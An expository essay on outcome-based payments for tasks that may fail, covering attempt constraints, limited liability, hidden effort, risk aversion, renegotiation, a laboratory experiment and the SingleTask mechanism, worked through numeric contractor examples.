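# Paying agents to attempt tasks that may fail: outcome-based payments when the cost of trying is not recovered

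## The setting: assigned tasks, uncertain success and costs that are not refunded

Outcome-based payments reward an agent for completing a task, regardless of how much work it took. Economists and computer scientists study them in settings where a payer (called the "center" or "principal" in technical papers) assigns tasks to self-interested agents. Attempting a task costs the agent something, and the attempt may fail however hard the agent works. The payer could be a company that outsources a project, or a shipper whose parcel may go missing on any leg of its route.

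A contractor must spend 60 to attempt a task and succeeds nine times in ten. These figures describe an agent in Porter, Ronen and colleagues' *Fault tolerant mechanism design* (2008), where the completed task is worth 210 to the payer. The attempt is worth making because it yields 189 on average and costs 60. If the payer offered a fixed wage of 80, however, the contractor would keep 20 after attempting the task but all 80 after doing nothing. Raising the wage would not help, because doing nothing would still leave the contractor 60 better off.

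The payer offers money only for success. Each attempt costs the contractor 60 and succeeds nine times in ten, so a payment of 60 brings in 54 on average, a loss of 6 per attempt. To break even, the contractor needs 60/0.9, or about 66.67, for each success, because that payment must also cover the cost of failed attempts.

The central assumption is that nobody refunds an agent's cost of attempting a task. In *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (2014), the agent incurs this cost as soon as it attempts the task, whether or not it succeeds. The paper's running example is an imaginary film company that has given much of its rendering work to a very cheap bidder, PoorRender Ltd, and now wants to consider each bidder's chance of success as well as its price.

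The attempt cost is c. The task succeeds with probability p if the agent tries and p0 if it does not. For the contractor p0 is zero, but it can be positive elsewhere, since a badly managed project sometimes succeeds anyway. A completed task is worth V to the payer, who pays b after a success and a after a failure, where a may be negative. The payment difference is b − a.

### The order of events

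Porter and colleagues assume at the outset that agents always attempt the tasks they receive. Once trying is a choice, their sequence of events runs as follows:

1. The agent privately learns its type, meaning its attempt cost and success probability for each task.
2. It reports a type to the payer, which may or may not be the true one.
3. The payer uses all the reports to assign the tasks, and offers each agent a contract: a payment for every result that could come about. The agent accepts or refuses.
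4. The agent decides whether to try, and spends c if it does.
5. The payer sees which tasks succeeded and pays what the contract lays down.

The record in the last step is the completion vector, which has a 1 for each completed task and a 0 for each task not completed. Porter and colleagues give the example of a company with two projects, worth 300 and 200. One contractor can complete the first with probability 0.8 at a cost of 100, and another can complete the second with probability 0.9 at a cost of 90. If both try, the completion vector is (1,1) with probability 0.72, (0,1) with probability 0.18, (1,0) with probability 0.08 and (0,0) with probability 0.02. The average value to the company is 420, and subtracting the contractors' total cost of 190 leaves an expected welfare of 230. Payments don't affect this figure because they only move money between the company and the contractors.

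An agent's expected utility is its average pay minus its attempt cost. If the first contractor gets 200 for success and nothing for failure, its expected utility is 0.8 × 200 − 100 = 60. Judging a contract by this average assumes that the agent is risk-neutral, meaning that it does not mind how widely the results vary around the average. With a success payment of 70, the contractor from the opening example has a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 60. The average gain is 3, so a risk-neutral contractor accepts, but a more cautious one might well refuse. Porter and colleagues assume risk neutrality and leave relaxing that assumption to later research.

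The completion vector does not record effort. It shows the same zero for a contractor who worked but was unlucky as for one who never started. Economists call this hidden effort.

### Accepting, reporting and attempting

Each of the agent's three decisions puts a condition on the contract. For acceptance it is the participation constraint: accepting must give the agent at least as much as refusing, which the models usually set at zero. For an agent who intends to work, this reads

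pb + (1 − p)a − c ≥ 0.

The attempt constraint compares trying with accepting the task and then not trying:

pb + (1 − p)a − c ≥ p0b + (1 − p0)a.

The fixed wage of 80 satisfies the participation constraint, since even a contractor who works ends up 20 ahead. But it fails the attempt constraint by the full 60 cost of working, because only a difference in payment can give the agent a reason to work.

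One way to create a difference in pay between success and failure is to fine failure. Many models exclude fines by assuming limited liability, which requires every payment to the agent to be zero or more. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, justify this rule by the unequal roles of the two sides, and add that it removes trivial but unrealistic solutions. An agent's rent is the amount it expects to keep after covering the cost of its attempt. A success payment of 80 brings the contractor 72 on average, which is 12 more than the attempt costs, so its rent is 12.

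Getting agents to report truthfully is harder, because the payer uses the reports to choose among them. Suppose the company with two projects asks contractors for their types, picks those who look best and pays 200 for each completed task. Porter and colleagues point out that an agent with a low cost will then exaggerate its reliability. For example, suppose a third contractor could try the first project for 10 and has a one in ten chance of completing it. This contractor expects to gain 0.1 × 200 − 10 = 10 from winning the project, so it claims to be almost certain of success. If the company believes the claim, the expected welfare from that project falls from 140 to 20.

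A mechanism is truthful if an agent does best by reporting its true cost and success probability. It is truthful in dominant strategies if truthful reporting is best whatever the other agents report. It is truthful ex post if truthful reporting is best whenever the others also report truthfully, whatever their true costs and probabilities are. Neither version requires an agent to have beliefs about how its rivals' costs and probabilities are distributed.

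The revelation principle lets us consider only procedures that ask agents for their types outright, because an honest and obedient procedure can achieve whatever any other procedure can achieve in equilibrium. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, explains it by imagining a trustworthy mediator who takes over an existing procedure, however complicated, in which people lie and disobey to their own advantage. The mediator asks everyone for the truth, works out what lies they would have told and which instructions they would have ignored, and recommends to each person the action they would have ended up taking. Nobody gains by deceiving the mediator, since that would amount to deceiving themselves.

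### Paying agents for their effect on everyone else

The best-known truthful mechanism is the second-price auction. Suppose for now that nobody fails, and that two contractors can do the task at costs of 60 and 100. Each names a cost. The payer gives the task to the contractor who names the lower cost and pays it the amount the other named, which is 100 if both are honest. The winner's report does not affect its pay. If the cheaper contractor had named 90, it would still have received 100. If it had named 110, it would have lost the job and the gain of 40 that came with it. The more expensive contractor could win only by naming less than 60, and would then receive 60 for work that costs it 100. If only one contractor is willing to work for less than V, the payer pays V.

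The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism extends the idea to many tasks and many possible assignments. The payer chooses the assignment with the highest total reported welfare. It then pays each agent the welfare of everyone else, including the payer, when the agent takes part, minus the welfare they could have reached without it. In the two-contractor example, the others have 210 when the cheaper contractor takes part, because the payer gets the completed task and the rival spends nothing. Without the cheaper contractor, they would have 210 − 100 = 110. The cheaper contractor is therefore paid the difference of 100, which is again the second price.

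The same comparison determines whether an agent pays or receives money. In the lecture slides *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, agents whose presence makes others worse off pay, agents whose presence makes others better off receive money, and agents who do not affect the outcome pay nothing.

Honest reporting is in an agent's interest because the agent's payment minus its own cost equals total welfare minus an amount it cannot influence. That amount depends only on what the other agents could do without it. The agent therefore wants the payer to find the assignment with the greatest welfare, and a false report cannot help with that and may prevent it.

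The mechanism does not ensure that payments stay within a budget. *Mechanism Design Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) calls this its main drawback and gives the example of a public project such as a bridge, where the taxes that induce people to state honestly what the bridge is worth to them typically do not add up to its cost. Uncertain success adds another difficulty, because an agent's effect on others then depends on a probability that only the agent knows. Porter and colleagues deal with this by making the payment depend on the actual result.

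### Honest, deliberate and irrational failure

Porter and colleagues classify failures, which appear as zeros in the completion vector, by the agent's motive. In an honest failure, the agent makes a full effort but the task still fails. In a deliberate failure, the agent accepts the task but does not try because it wants to save the attempt cost, like the contractor on a fixed wage. An irrational agent acts against its own interests, for instance by failing on purpose when success would have paid better.

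Porter and colleagues' formal model covers only honest failure. They argue informally that many of their positive results also hold when agents fail deliberately, because their payments, like those of Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, tie each agent's utility to total welfare. If skipping a task raised welfare, the payer would not have assigned that task to anyone. The argument has a gap when one task can start only after another has succeeded. An agent that fails early may then avoid the cost of later tasks, and they say they do not know how to extend their result to that case. In the earlier 2002 conference version, which went online as Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2013), *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty*, they claimed that all their results carry over to deliberate failure.

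They leave irrational failure to future work and consider it the hardest kind to handle. Besides failing at its own task, an irrational agent may cause rational agents to change their behaviour, and it is unclear how to model that.

### Hidden types and hidden effort

This setting draws on both mechanism design and contract theory. Mechanism design mainly studies adverse selection, where agents' types are hidden and the problem is to get honest reports. Contract theory studies moral hazard, where effort is hidden and the problem is to get agents to do the work. Dütting and colleagues make the same distinction, and one of their examples of a contract-theory problem is a generative AI agent that writes a marketing campaign. Providers usually charge per token or by subscription, so the customer pays for the attempt. A performance-based contract would instead base payment on profit or audience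 engagement.

A pair of examples in Myerson's lecture shows how much depends on which of the two is hidden. A project needs 100 in capital and returns 240 if it succeeds. It succeeds with probability 1/2 under a diligent manager and 1/4 under one who abuses the position for private benefits worth 30. The manager has no money of his own to lose. To make diligence worthwhile for him, the investors must promise him 120 if the project succeeds, which costs them 60 on average. Before this payment, the project earns an average of only 20 above its capital, so the investors would lose 40 on average and do not invest.

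Myerson then keeps the same probabilities but makes them depend on whether the manager is competent, which the manager knows but cannot change. The investors can ask managers whether they are competent and fund only those who say yes. If they pay these managers only the normal cost of their time, an incompetent manager has no reason to lie, and the investors keep the whole 20.

When an agent's costs and effort are both hidden, the payer cannot solve the two problems separately. *Contracts with Private Cost per Unit-of-Effort* (Alon, Dütting and Talgam-Cohen, 2021) studies an agent whose cost per unit of effort is private and whose action the payer cannot see. The paper notes that an auction can enforce an allocation, whereas a contract can only recommend an action. If only costs are hidden, payments can be set so that agents report them truthfully, as long as reporting a higher cost never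 gets an agent more work. Alon and colleagues prove that this condition is no longer enough when effort is also hidden, because an agent can misreport its cost and also take a different action from the one recommended.

An agent's risk also depends on when it spends. *Auctions with Contract Design* (Bu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analyses bidders, such as advertisers, who invest in quality before the auction, so the losers also forfeit what they spent. The auctioneer rewards the winner in proportion to the resulting quality, and as the number of bidders grows, the most profitable reward approaches the full value of that quality to the auctioneer. In Porter and colleagues' model, an agent spends nothing until it has been assigned a task, so its risk is that its own attempt will fail.

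## One agent and one task: how large the success payment must be

Suppose the payer knows the agent's attempt cost and its chances of success, and only the agent's effort is hidden. Collecting the payments on one side of the attempt constraint turns it into

(p − p0)(b − a) ≥ c.

Trying raises the chance of success by p − p0, and the agent receives b − a more for a success than for a failure. Trying therefore adds (p − p0)(b − a) to the agent's average pay, and this must cover the attempt cost c for the agent to try. Because only the difference between the payments matters here, adding 50 to both does not affect effort, though it does help satisfy the participation constraint, pb + (1 − p)a ≥ c.

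If an idle agent never succeeds and failure pays nothing, both constraints reduce to pb ≥ c. A success payment of c/p meets them exactly and leaves the agent no rent. For the contractor in the opening example, this is the break-even payment of 66.67. The payer then keeps 0.9 × (210 − 66.67) = 129 on average, which is the whole expected welfare, so hidden effort costs the payer nothing. *Anonymous Contracts* (Brüstle, Dütting and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same holds with many agents, as long as the payer sees each agent's own result and can set each one's payment separately.

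### When a task may succeed without the agent

Now let p0 be 0.3, so the project has a 30% chance of success even if the contractor does nothing. A success payment of 66.67 no longer works, because the contractor only breaks even by trying but gets 0.3 × 66.67 = 20 on average by staying idle. To satisfy the attempt constraint, the success payment must exceed the failure payment by at least 60/(0.9 − 0.3) = 100. Under limited liability the payer cannot set the failure payment below zero, and raising it above zero would raise the required success payment by the same amount. The cheapest contract therefore pays 100 for success and nothing for failure. Average pay is 90, and the contractor's rent is 30.

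In general, average pay is pc/(p − p0), and subtracting the attempt cost leaves a rent of

c·p0/(p − p0).

The contractor could collect exactly this amount by doing nothing, since 0.3 × 100 = 30. The payer cannot reduce it, even knowing the contractor's exact cost, because the contractor would then do better by not trying. Economists call high pay that serves to secure effort "efficiency wages", the opening topic of Rasmusen's textbook chapter *Further Topics in Moral Hazard* (2005).

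The rent rises steeply as p0 approaches p. In the figures below, the cost is fixed at 60, p at 0.9 and the value of the task at 210.

| Chance of success without trying | Success payment | Average pay | Rent | Payer's gain if the agent tries | Payer's gain if it offers no pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.67 | 60 | 0 | 129 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 90 | 30 | 99 | 63 |
| 0.6 | 200 | 180 | 120 | 9 | 126 |

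In the last row an attempt is still worth making, since it adds 0.3 × 210 = 63 in value and costs 60. But the payer does far better by offering nothing and relying on the chance of success without an attempt. The same problem arises to a lesser degree at p0 = 0.3. An attempt there adds 0.6V and costs 60, so it is worthwhile once V reaches 100. But the payer must pay 90 on average to get the attempt, so it wants one only once V reaches 150. Tasks worth between 100 and 150 therefore go unattempted because of the rent.

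If the contractor could pay a fine, the payer could eliminate the rent by charging 30 for failure and paying 70 for success, which keeps the difference at 100 and lowers average pay to 60. More drastically, the payer could sell the contractor the project. *Algorithmic Contract Theory* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) describes a payer who charges the highest expected welfare the project can produce, here 129, and lets the contractor keep whatever the project yields. On average, the contractor breaks even if it tries and loses money if it doesn't. *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts* (Stole, 1993) makes the same point for an agent who chooses how much effort to make. A risk-neutral agent who owns the result chooses the efficient amount, even though nobody is watching.

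Harris and Raviv (1979) concluded that the payer gains nothing from monitoring a risk-neutral agent. This holds when the contractor can pay the fine of 30, because the payer already gets the whole surplus. It fails under limited liability, because a payer who could see whether the contractor tried could pay 60 for trying and avoid paying the rent.

### The cost of making the agent bear the risk

So far the agent has been risk-neutral. A risk-averse agent wants extra pay for the risk of working and getting nothing. Suppose a payment of w gives the agent utility √w, trying reduces its utility by 3, and p0 is zero. A payer who could see effort would pay a flat 9 for trying, because √9 = 3.

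When effort is hidden, pay has to depend on the result. Failure pays nothing, and the success payment b must satisfy p√b ≥ 3, so the smallest possible b is 9/p². The agent receives it with probability p, so average pay is 9/p, compared with 9 when effort is visible. At p = 0.9, the success payment is 11.11 and average pay is 10. At p = 0.1, they are 900 and 90.

The extra 81 benefits no one. The agent ends up exactly as well off as if it had refused the job, whereas the contractor in the earlier example kept a rent of 30. The problem is worst for tasks that are unlikely to succeed. A task with a one-in-ten chance of success is worth paying for once V reaches 90 if effort is visible, but V has to reach 900 if effort is hidden. When an honest attempt always succeeds, a failure proves that the agent did not try, and the cost of risk disappears.

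*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom 1979) proved a general version. If the agent is risk-averse and dislikes effort, and no result proves that the agent was idle, then the best contract based on results alone is strictly worse than what the two sides could agree on if effort were visible. In one example, a repairman's effort determines the average time a machine runs before it breaks down. With visible effort, the repairman gets a flat 1/4 and puts in one unit of effort. With hidden effort, the pay starts at 1/16 for an immediate breakdown and rises ever faster with running time, and the repairman puts in half a unit. Welfare, measured as a weighted sum of the two sides' utilities, falls from 3/4 to 9/16. Part of the loss comes from the risk the repairman bears. The rest arises because the payer accepts less effort to reduce that risk, an option it doesn't have when the agent can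 only try or not try.

### More than two possible results

Many tasks can partly succeed. In an example from Dütting and colleagues' 2026 introduction, the payer receives 0, 1 or 7. The agent can do nothing, which yields 0 for certain. It can spend 1, which yields 1 or 7 with equal probability. Or it can spend 2, which yields 7 with probability 5/6 and 1 otherwise. The payer sets a payment of zero or more for each result.

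The standard way to find the best payments is to work out, for each action, the cheapest payments that make the agent prefer it to all the others. The payer then chooses the action that leaves the most money after paying the agent. If the agent is risk-neutral, finding the cheapest payments for an action is a linear program, meaning that the amount to be minimized and every constraint are weighted sums of the payments, with fixed weights. A computer can solve it quickly even with many actions and results.

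In this example, spending 2 instead of 1 costs the agent 1 more and shifts a third of the probability from the middle result to the top one. To get the agent to spend 2, the payment for the top result must therefore exceed the payment for the middle one by at least 3. The cheapest way is to pay 3 for the top result and nothing for the others. Average pay is then 2.5, and the payer keeps 6 − 2.5 = 3.5. To get the agent to spend 1, an average payment of 1 is enough, such as by paying 2 for the top result, and the payer keeps 4 − 1 = 3. The payer therefore prefers that the agent spend 2, which leaves the agent a rent of 0.5. A fixed commission on everything the agent produces could not earn the payer more than 3, because it also rewards the middle result, which is less likely when the agent spends 2.

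The action-by-action method comes from Grossman and Hart's *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem* (1983), which developed it for agents who may be risk-averse. The payer first chooses how much utility each result gives the agent, then converts that utility into money. In the square-root example, writing u for √b turns the attempt constraint into pu ≥ 3 and the payer's expected bill into pu². The constraint is a straight line and the bill is a bowl-shaped curve, so the lowest bill that meets the constraint is easy to find. Earlier work had usually checked only that the agent would not gain from a slightly different effort. Mirrlees had shown that this shortcut is invalid in general, because an agent with no reason to work slightly less may still have reason to stop working. Holmstrom also used the shortcut, and admitted he could not say when one of the assumptions it needs would hold.

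Suppose the agent again chooses only between trying and not trying, and is risk-neutral with limited liability. The payer should then put all the money on the result with the highest likelihood ratio, q/q0, where q is the result's probability if the agent tries and q0 is its probability if the agent does not. A payment of t for a result costs the payer qt on average when the agent tries, and adds (q − q0)t to the agent's gain from trying. Each unit of average pay therefore adds 1 − q0/q to that gain, which is largest when q/q0 is largest. For the contractor with p0 = 0.3, the ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3 for success and 0.1/0.7, or one seventh, for failure.

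With a risk-averse agent the payer spreads the money over several results, and Holmstrom showed that pay still follows the strength of the evidence for effort. A better result can therefore earn less than a worse one. In an example of Stole's, a hard-working agent produces a low, middle or high result with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and a lazy one with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The payer should pay least for the middle result, because it is four times as likely from the lazy agent, while a low result is only weak evidence of laziness. An agent who can throw output away would then turn middle results into low ones, and to prevent this the payer has to use payments that never fall as the result improves.

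Some actions cannot be induced by any contract. Suppose the contractor with p0 = 0.3 has a third option, a half-hearted attempt that costs 40 and succeeds with probability 0.6. The contractor will prefer this to idleness only if the payment difference is at least 40/0.3, or about 133, and will prefer it to a full attempt only if the difference is at most 20/0.3, or about 67. No payment difference meets both conditions, so no contract can induce the half-hearted attempt.

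The reason is that the contractor could toss a coin to choose between idleness and a full attempt. This also succeeds with probability 0.6, so it earns the same average pay under every contract, but it costs only 30 on average. Under any contract, either idleness or the full attempt must therefore leave the contractor better off than the half-hearted attempt. Hermalin and Katz (1991) generalized this argument in *Moral Hazard and Verifiability*, showing that the payer can induce an action if and only if no random mixture of the other actions produces the same probabilities of results at a lower average cost. The coin-toss argument shows why an action cannot be induced when a cheaper mixture exists. The converse follows from the mathematics of linear programs, because whenever no contract induces an action, the numbers that prove this can be rescaled into the weights of a cheaper mixture.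 If the half-hearted attempt cost 25, no equivalent mixture would be cheaper, and paying 100 more for success than for failure would induce it.

With only two actions, the test excludes very little. Payments for results can induce any attempt that changes the probability of some result the payer can see, but not costly care that leaves all those probabilities unchanged.

### Quitting midway

An agent often spends its attempt cost in stages and learns as it goes. Suppose the original contractor, who never succeeds without trying, first spends 40, then learns how the task is going and must spend another 20 to finish. With probability 7/8, finishing is certain to succeed, and with probability 1/8, it succeeds with a chance of only 0.2. The overall chance of success is 7/8 + 0.2/8 = 0.9 and the total cost is 60, so at signing the job has the same cost and chance of success as before.

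Once the contractor has spent the 40, it cannot recover that money, so it compares only the remaining cost of 20 with the payment it expects from finishing. If success pays 66.67, finishing after bad news brings 0.2 × 66.67 = 13.33 on average, so the contractor quits. But a successful task is worth 210, so finishing would produce 0.2 × 210 = 42 on average, and quitting loses the difference between that and the remaining cost, 42 − 20 = 22.

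The contractor will continue only if the payment difference is at least 20/0.2 = 100. A payment difference equal to V works even if the payer can't predict what news will arrive. The contractor then gains the full value that finishing the task adds, so it continues exactly when the expected value covers the remaining cost. If the chance of success had dropped to 0.05, continuing would add an expected 10.5 and cost 20, so the contractor would rightly stop. With a payment difference of 500, it would spend the 20 anyway. The 2026 introduction gives the more general result that an agent who receives the full value of whatever it produces chooses the action with the highest expected welfare.

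Under limited liability, though, the payer will not want to raise the success payment enough to prevent quitting. A success payment of 210 leaves it with nothing, and a payment of 100 leaves it with 0.9 × 110 = 99 on average. If it accepts that the contractor will quit after bad news, a payment of 65.71 is enough to get the work started, and the payer keeps 126.25 on average. Quitting wastes 2.75 on average, but preventing it would cost the payer about ten times as much. The payer has a reason to set the difference between the success and failure payments at 210 only if the contractor can buy the project for 129 in advance.

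Holmstrom considered the same kind of delay for a risk-averse agent who learns how hard the task is after signing. The best contract has the same general form as before, except that each payment now reflects an average over everything the agent might have learned. Because the same contract applies whatever the agent learns, the payer may want the agent to work harder after some news and less after other news.

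### When the payer can go back on the contract

Each of these contracts depends on the payer keeping its word. After a success, the payer has a completed task worth 210 and owes 66.67, so it would gain by refusing to pay. Even before then, once the contractor has spent 40 and received good news, it will finish for anything above 20, so the payer could cancel the contract and offer 21. A contractor who expects either move won't start. The payer therefore benefits from being unable to back out, usually through a contract that a court will enforce, which requires the court to be able to tell whether the task is complete.

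Even when no court can enforce a contract, the payer may keep its promise to protect its reputation. Holmstrom observed that contracts inside firms seldom specify what information the firm will use to judge performance. He thought that firms honour the unwritten terms because they care about their reputation in the labour market. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) studied contracts that must be self-enforcing in this way.

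A rough calculation shows when the payer's concern for its reputation is enough to make it pay. Suppose it has one such task a year, expects to earn 129 from each, and will never find another contractor if it once refuses to pay. It will make the success payment of 66.67 if it values money a year from now at 34 per cent or more of money today. If a task has the same attempt cost and expected welfare, but a one-in-ten chance of success and a value of 1,890, the success payment is 600. The payer will make that payment only if it values next year's money at 82 per cent or more of money today. A lower chance of success therefore makes the payer's promise less credible, because the payment it must promise is larger.

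If the agent is risk-averse, renegotiating the payment can weaken its incentive to try, even when both sides want the change. The agent with square-root utility and a one-in-ten chance of earning 900 values that chance the same as a sure 9, while the payer expects to pay 90. After the agent has tried, but before anyone knows the result, both would therefore gain by replacing the prize with a fixed payment of, say, 20. But an agent who expects this swap can collect the 20 without trying. Fudenberg and Tirole (1990), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts*, showed that if the two sides can renegotiate at this point, no contract makes the agent work hard for certain, and in equilibrium the agent randomizes its choice of effort.

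Hermalin and Katz found that renegotiation can help instead if the payer learns something about the agent's effort that it could not prove in court. Suppose the payer in the example sees whether the agent tried. It can offer 9 to an agent who tried, and the agent will accept. An agent who did not try cannot win the prize, so the payer need not offer it anything. The agent therefore tries, and the payer spends 9 instead of 90.

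### A laboratory test

Hoppe and Schmitz (2018), in *Hidden Action and Outcome Contractibility*, tested the attempt constraint on 754 students at the University of Cologne. They paired each payer anonymously with an agent for a single round. The agent could roll a die at a cost of 4. The payer received 26 if the roll was a success, meaning two or more, and 14 if it was a one or the agent didn't roll. The two players bargained over the agent's pay by exchanging offers, and each received 5 if they failed to agree. In the terms used here, c is 4, p is 5/6 and p0 is zero, so the agent should roll if the payment difference is at least 4.8.

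The experiment had eight versions, which differed in three ways. In half of them the payer could not see whether the agent rolled, and in the other half the contract could specify a roll. Pay could depend on the result in half the versions, while in the rest only the payer learned the result, so the agent had to get the same pay either way. Half the versions also let the players send each other free-form messages. Each version had 46 to 48 pairs, and the table gives the share of all pairs in which the agent rolled.

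| Contract and communication | Roll hidden | Roll specified in the contract possible |
|---|---|---|
| Pay can depend on the result, no messages | 61% | 81% |
| Pay can depend on the result, messages | 81% | 87% |
| Same pay for every result, no messages | 6% | 70% |
| Same pay for every result, messages | 40% | 65% |

Hidden effort did little harm when pay could depend on the result, but severe harm when it could not. The individual contracts are consistent with this. With hidden rolls, result-based pay and no messages, 43 pairs signed a contract. The payment difference was at least 4.8 in 32 of these contracts, and 27 of those 32 agents rolled, compared with only one of the other 11.

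Messages helped even when, in theory, the contract already gave the agent enough reason to roll. Hoppe and Schmitz attribute this to payers' doubts that the agent understood that rolling was in its own interest. The choice of contracts fits that explanation. Without messages, the most common contract paid 7 for failure and 15 for success, which gives the agent a strong incentive to roll and leaves each side with 7 if it does not. With messages, the most common contract paid 9 and 15, which splits the gains equally if the agent rolls but leaves the payer with only 5 if it does not. Risk aversion is a poor explanation for the gap between 61 and 81 per cent. Messages should not make people less risk-averse, yet the gap between hidden and specified rolls was no longer statistically significant once players could write to each other.

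When pay could not depend on the result, a purely selfish agent would never roll, and the two sides should settle on a wage of 7. Half of the pairs who signed a contract without messages chose that wage. With messages, 40 per cent of agents rolled anyway, and 25 of 47 contracts set a wage of 10 or more, compared with 9 of 40 without messages. Eight of the nine agents who got 14 rolled. About two thirds of the conversations that led to a roll contained a promise, and almost none of the others did. Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that agents feel guilty about breaking their word.

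The experiment was a mild test in one respect, because Hoppe and Schmitz allowed only contracts under which neither player could lose money, so the pay after a failure always covered the cost of rolling. People may well insist on this when they are free to choose. *Principals' principles when agents' actions are hidden* (Keser and Willinger, 2000) reports an earlier experiment with hidden effort in which payers designed their contracts so that the agent never risked a loss. Under such a rule, the contractor with a cost of 60 and a success probability of 0.9 would get 60 for failure and 126.67 for success, which raises its average pay from 60 to 120.

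## Agents who privately know their cost and chance of success

So far we have assumed that the payer knows what an attempt costs the agent and how likely the attempt is to succeed. Often only the agent knows, so the payer has to ask. Porter and colleagues illustrate the problem with a task worth 210 and three agents. The third agent is the contractor from the opening example.

| Agent | Attempt cost | Chance of success | Expected welfare if chosen |
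|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.5 | 75 |
| 2 | 100 | 1.0 | 110 |
| 3 | 60 | 0.9 | 129 |

The payer should choose agent 3, which is neither the cheapest nor the most reliable. To work this out, the payer needs both the cost and the chance of success from every agent.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a natural candidate for getting honest reports, pays the winner for its effect on everyone else's welfare. The payer can only calculate that effect in advance by using the winner's reported chance of success. If everyone is honest, the payer expects 189 from agent 3 and could have had 110 without it, so agent 3 receives 79 and keeps 19 after paying for the attempt.

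Now suppose agent 1 claims to be certain of success. Its reported welfare rises to 210 − 30 = 180, so it wins. The others could have reached a welfare of 129 without it, so it receives 210 − 129 = 81 whether or not it tries. It gains 51 if it tries, after its cost of 30, and 81 if it does nothing. Agent 3 would also do better by claiming certainty, since its pay would rise from 79 to 100. Every agent should report a probability of 1, because a higher report makes winning more likely and raises the winner's pay. Similarly, the film company in *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* would pay 180 to a contractor with costs of 100 and an even chance of failing, because the contractor claims it cannot fail.

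In an ordinary second-price auction, contractors do best by reporting their costs truthfully because each contractor's cost matters only to that contractor. A contractor's chance of success also affects what the payer gets, so economists call such values interdependent. Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001) showed that with interdependent values, a payer who collects reports only once generally cannot secure the best assignment. Mezzetti (2004) showed that a second round of reports can overcome this problem. *Trust-Based Mechanisms* points out that the payer does not need a second round if it can wait to see whether the task succeeds before it pays.

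### Paying for the result instead of the report

Porter and colleagues' solution for one task, which they call SingleTask, replaces the winner's reported chance of success with the actual result. It works as follows:

1. Each agent reports an attempt cost and a chance of success.
2. The payer calculates pV − c from each report and gives the task to the agent with the highest figure. If no figure is positive, nobody gets the task.
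3. The payer finds the best welfare available without the winner, h. This is the highest figure among the other agents, or zero if none of them has a positive one.
4. The winner receives V − h if it completes the task and pays h if it does not. The other agents receive nothing.

With honest reports, agent 3 wins and h is 110. It receives 100 for success and pays 110 for failure, so it expects

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 110 − 60 = 19.

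This is the amount by which its presence raises expected welfare, from 110 to 129.

The contract can be understood as a sale in which the winner buys the project for h and collects its full value, V, if it succeeds. The purchase is worth pV − c to an agent that intends to try, so SingleTask amounts to a second-price auction of the project. If the payer knew everything about the contractor, it could charge the contractor 129 for the project. Here the payer does not know what the project is worth to each bidder, so competition sets the price at 110.

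The payer keeps h, here 110, whether or not the agent succeeds. If agent 3 succeeds, the payer receives a task worth 210 and pays 100. If agent 3 fails, the payer has no completed task but collects 110 from the agent. The agent therefore bears all the risk, gaining 40 nine times in ten and losing 170 otherwise.

If every attempt is sure to succeed, SingleTask works like an ordinary second-price auction, and V − h is the second-lowest cost. If attempts cost nothing, the winner receives V for success and pays p₂V either way, where p₂ is the next-highest reported chance of success. Its expected gain is (p − p₂)V, where p is its true chance of success, so it expects to gain only if p exceeds p₂.

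The mechanism maximizes welfare, not the payer's profit. If agent 3 were the only bidder, h would be zero, so the payer would give agent 3 the full 210 for success and keep nothing.

### Why agents report honestly and then try

Suppose first that the winner always tries. Its expected utility is

p(V − h) − (1 − p)h − c = pV − c − h.

Here p and c are the agent's true chance and cost, while h comes entirely from the other agents' reports. The agent's own report affects only whether it wins. It is better off winning when pV − c is greater than h and losing when it is smaller, and an honest report produces this result. This holds even if the others are dishonest, because their reports only set the price h, so honest reporting is a dominant strategy.

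An honest agent never expects a loss from taking part, because a winner's pV − c is at least h and a loser gets zero. When everyone is honest, the payer picks the agent with the highest expected welfare. The payer never makes a loss, because it keeps h, which is never negative.

The winner may instead be able to choose whether to try. It receives V − h for success and −h for failure, a difference of V. If an idle agent never succeeds, trying adds pV to the winner's average pay and costs c, so the winner tries exactly when pV ≥ c. An honest winner meets this condition because its pV − c is at least h, which is zero or more. Agent 3 would lose 110 by doing nothing and expects to gain 19 by trying.

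The first proof still holds when the agent can win and then not try, because that option makes no lie profitable. Winning is worth the larger of pV − c and zero, minus h. If pV − c is below h, the agent gains nothing by winning, whether or not it tries, so it still has no reason to lie to get the contract.

This confirms, for a single task, Porter and colleagues' informal argument about deliberate failure. Because the payment difference equals the full value of the task, a winner that receives bad news midway also chooses efficiently whether to quit.

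The proof needs one change if the project may succeed without anyone trying. Suppose it has a 0.3 chance of succeeding without an attempt, whoever holds it. The payer can already expect 63 by hiring nobody, so it should not sell the project for less than that. If the contractor with a cost of 60 and a success probability of 0.9 is the only bidder, it pays 63 for the project and collects 210 if the project succeeds. It expects 66 from trying and nothing from idling, so it tries. The payer keeps 63, although it could keep 99 under limited liability if it knew the contractor's cost and chances. The contractor gets everything that the attempt adds, because without a rival bid the payer does not know how much more it could charge.

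### What the fine does

The fine of h for failure is mainly there to keep reports honest, not to make the winner work. The next table shows what happens when agent 1, whose true chance of success is one half, claims to be certain of success. It wins under all three payment rules, and h is 129. It would get zero if it reported honestly.

| Payment rule | Pay for success | Pay for failure | Expected gain if it tries | Gain if it does nothing |
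|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 81 | 81 | 51 | 81 |
| SingleTask without the fine | 81 | 0 | 10.5 | 0 |
| SingleTask | 81 | −129 | −54 | −129 |

Agent 1's lie puts it in agent 3's place, which lowers expected welfare from 129 to 75. Under SingleTask, agent 1 bears the whole loss of 54. Without the fine, it would earn 10.5 from the same lie.

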